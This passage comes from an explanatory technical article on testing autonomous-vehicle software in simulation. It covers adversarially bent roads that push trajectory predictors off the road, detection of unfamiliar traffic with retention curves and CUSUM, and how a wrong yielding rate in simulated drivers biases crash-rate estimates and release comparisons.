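Bahari and colleagues tried many bends for each scene and kept the one that drove the prediction furthest off the road. For three predictors trained on the first Argoverse dataset, the share of scenes with an off-road prediction rose from 1–2% to 63–82%. A rule-based model that follows lane centers stayed at 0%, so a drivable path existed. These are worst-case rates, selected in the same way as the most dangerous of 16 versions, so they don't mean that the predictors leave the road at most unfamiliar bends. But the researchers also searched maps of New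 York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar roads and found real places where the predictors failed.

Later methods reduced these failures by building more of the road's shape into the model. *Stay on Track* (2023) cut off-road predictions by more than 90% by using coordinates measured along and across the lane. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) added training penalties that lowered Wayformer's off-road measure on altered Argoverse 2 roads from 4.16 to 3.53. The measure fell proportionally more on the original roads, from 0.68 to 0.44, so the ratio between altered and original roads got worse even though the model improved on both.

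In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025), 66% of the paths from an existing predictor, HPTR, left the altered road, compared with 1.0% for a predictor guided by the road's boundaries. The low figure is expected from this design, and it is little evidence of how the predicted cars interact.

*Path Diffuser* tests a scenario generator on maps altered in the same way. The generator takes candidate paths that follow the lanes as input. At the end of six seconds, generated cars were 1.37 meters from the lane center on original maps and 1.52 meters on altered ones. Without the candidate paths, the distance rose from 1.25 meters on original maps to 1.90 meters on altered ones. A simpler diffusion model had the lowest off-road rate on altered maps (5.0%), but only because most of its cars hardly moved, as its final displacement error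 of 23 meters showed. A test that reports off-road rates should therefore also report a measure of movement.

Altering a map tests only how a generator handles a new road layout. Bending a Boston street doesn't change how its drivers behave, so a generator could pass every such test and still get the yielding rate wrong in Singapore.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

A generator would be safer to transfer if software could warn the developer about scenes the generator handles badly. The Shifts benchmark, published in 2021, used *retention curves* to evaluate such warnings for vehicle motion prediction. The evaluator replaces the model's predictions with the correct answers one at a time, starting with those the model rates as most uncertain. The curve plots the average error against the share of the model's own predictions that remain.

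Suppose four predictions have errors of 1, 1, 2 and 8 meters, an average of 3. If the model is least certain about the prediction with the 8-meter error, replacing it with the correct one lowers the average to 1. If the model is least certain about a prediction with a 1-meter error, the average falls only to 2.75. A smaller area under the curve is better, but it can come from more accurate predictions as well as from better uncertainty estimates, so the average error should be reported alongside it.

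Warnings of this kind fail when a model is confidently wrong. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, note that when accuracy collapses in unfamiliar traffic, often the predicted paths still look plausible and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise.

An alternative is to monitor the errors themselves. A standard method called CUSUM adds up evidence of a lasting change:

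Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ reaches h

Here eₜ is the latest prediction error. If errors are usually about 1 meter and rise to 2 in unfamiliar traffic, a developer might set k to 1.5 and h to 3. Each 1-meter error then lowers the sum by 0.5, though never below zero, and each 2-meter error raises it by 0.5. The alarm sounds after six 2-meter errors in a row. A higher threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection.

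Errors also rise in busy but familiar traffic. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore track separate low-error and high-error modes and adjust the threshold to the current one. This reduced delays and false alarms. Their 2026 method models how errors on familiar data change over time and needs no detailed knowledge of the new conditions. It has mathematical guarantees on detection delay and false alarms, and it shortened delays on three driving datasets. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) instead uses a gradient-based approach.

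These detectors were built for predictors, whose errors can be measured a few seconds later. A developer could monitor a generator the same way by running it as a predictor on recorded target traffic, but when it generates new scenarios, there is no correct future to compare them with. An alarm also doesn't show whether the junction or the drivers' behavior is unfamiliar. A wrong yielding rate might not cause an alarm, because the closest of several predicted paths can be accurate even if the generator predicts yielding too often or too rarely.

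### Effects on the safety estimate

The tested vehicle's estimated crash rate depends on how often the generator produces each kind of behavior:

crash rate = Σ_b p(b) · c(b)

Here p(b) is the share of encounters with behavior b, and c(b) is the probability that the vehicle crashes in such an encounter. The earlier example of two cities with different yielding rates showed that a wrong p can hide two thirds of the crashes. It can also make the worse of two software releases look better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that release A crashes only with drivers who don't yield, while release B handles them better but sometimes brakes too hard for drivers who do:

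| | Crashes when the driver yields | Crashes when the driver doesn't | Estimate with 80% yielding | Actual rate with 40% yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 0% | 5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Release B | 1% | 2% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

A developer using the source city's generator would choose release A, which crashes almost twice as often in the target city. Comparing releases in the same simulation doesn't remove the bias.

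Overly careful simulated traffic can hide risk. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a simulated car followed a leader that braked suddenly. A pilot test with the default parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model produced no contacts because the following car kept a large gap. A crash count of zero may therefore be due more to the simulated drivers than to the vehicle under test. The main experiment used drivers ranging from timid to aggressive in 4,200 braking tests, and measured the smallest gap as well as contacts.

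If the developer knows the local yielding rate, reweighting can correct part of the bias. In the example, each simulated encounter with a non-yielding driver should count three times (60% / 20%), and each encounter with a yielding driver half (40% / 80%). Ten crashes by release A in 1,000 simulated encounters then become an estimate of 30. But the estimate is based on ten crashes, so its 95% interval runs from about 14 to 55. Reweighting also can't add a behavior the generator never produces, or correct for a habit nobody has measured.

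*TeraSim* (2025) uses a related statistical method to make crashes more frequent in simulation while still producing an unbiased estimate of the crash rate per mile. The estimate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic. As the paper acknowledges, the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that traffic represents real driving.

### Evidence of local validity

Before relying on such an estimate, a tester should ask for the generator's yielding rates, accepted gaps and headways alongside those of local drivers, and for the number of recorded encounters behind each figure. The tester also needs the crash rate over all generated scenes, before any selection, and the results of a generator trained on local data, if one exists.

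Local crash records provide a separate check. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives each simulated driver a probability of briefly overlooking other vehicles, traffic lights or signs. It adjusts these probabilities until the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes match Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021. This match is weak evidence because the model was adjusted to produce it. A stronger test would adjust the model using some years of data and compare its simulated crashes with records from the other years.

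A generator can produce crashes at the correct rate even if the crashes themselves are unrealistic. Peng and colleagues compared how drivers braked before a crash and which side of the tested vehicle was hit. A tester could make the same comparisons with local records where these are detailed enough.

Testing whether a simulator correctly ranks two groups by crash rate is less demanding than testing whether it reproduces the rates themselves. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), simulated automated vehicles crash less often than simulated human drivers, in line with real-world findings. But the human drivers are modeled on highD, a set of German highway recordings, and the automated vehicles on Waymo's American data, so differences in roads and traffic could contribute to the gap in crash rates.

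Finally, the tester should ask for a list of junction types on the planned route that have no local recordings. At those junctions, the simulated drivers' habits still come from the source city, and nobody has checked whether local drivers share them.
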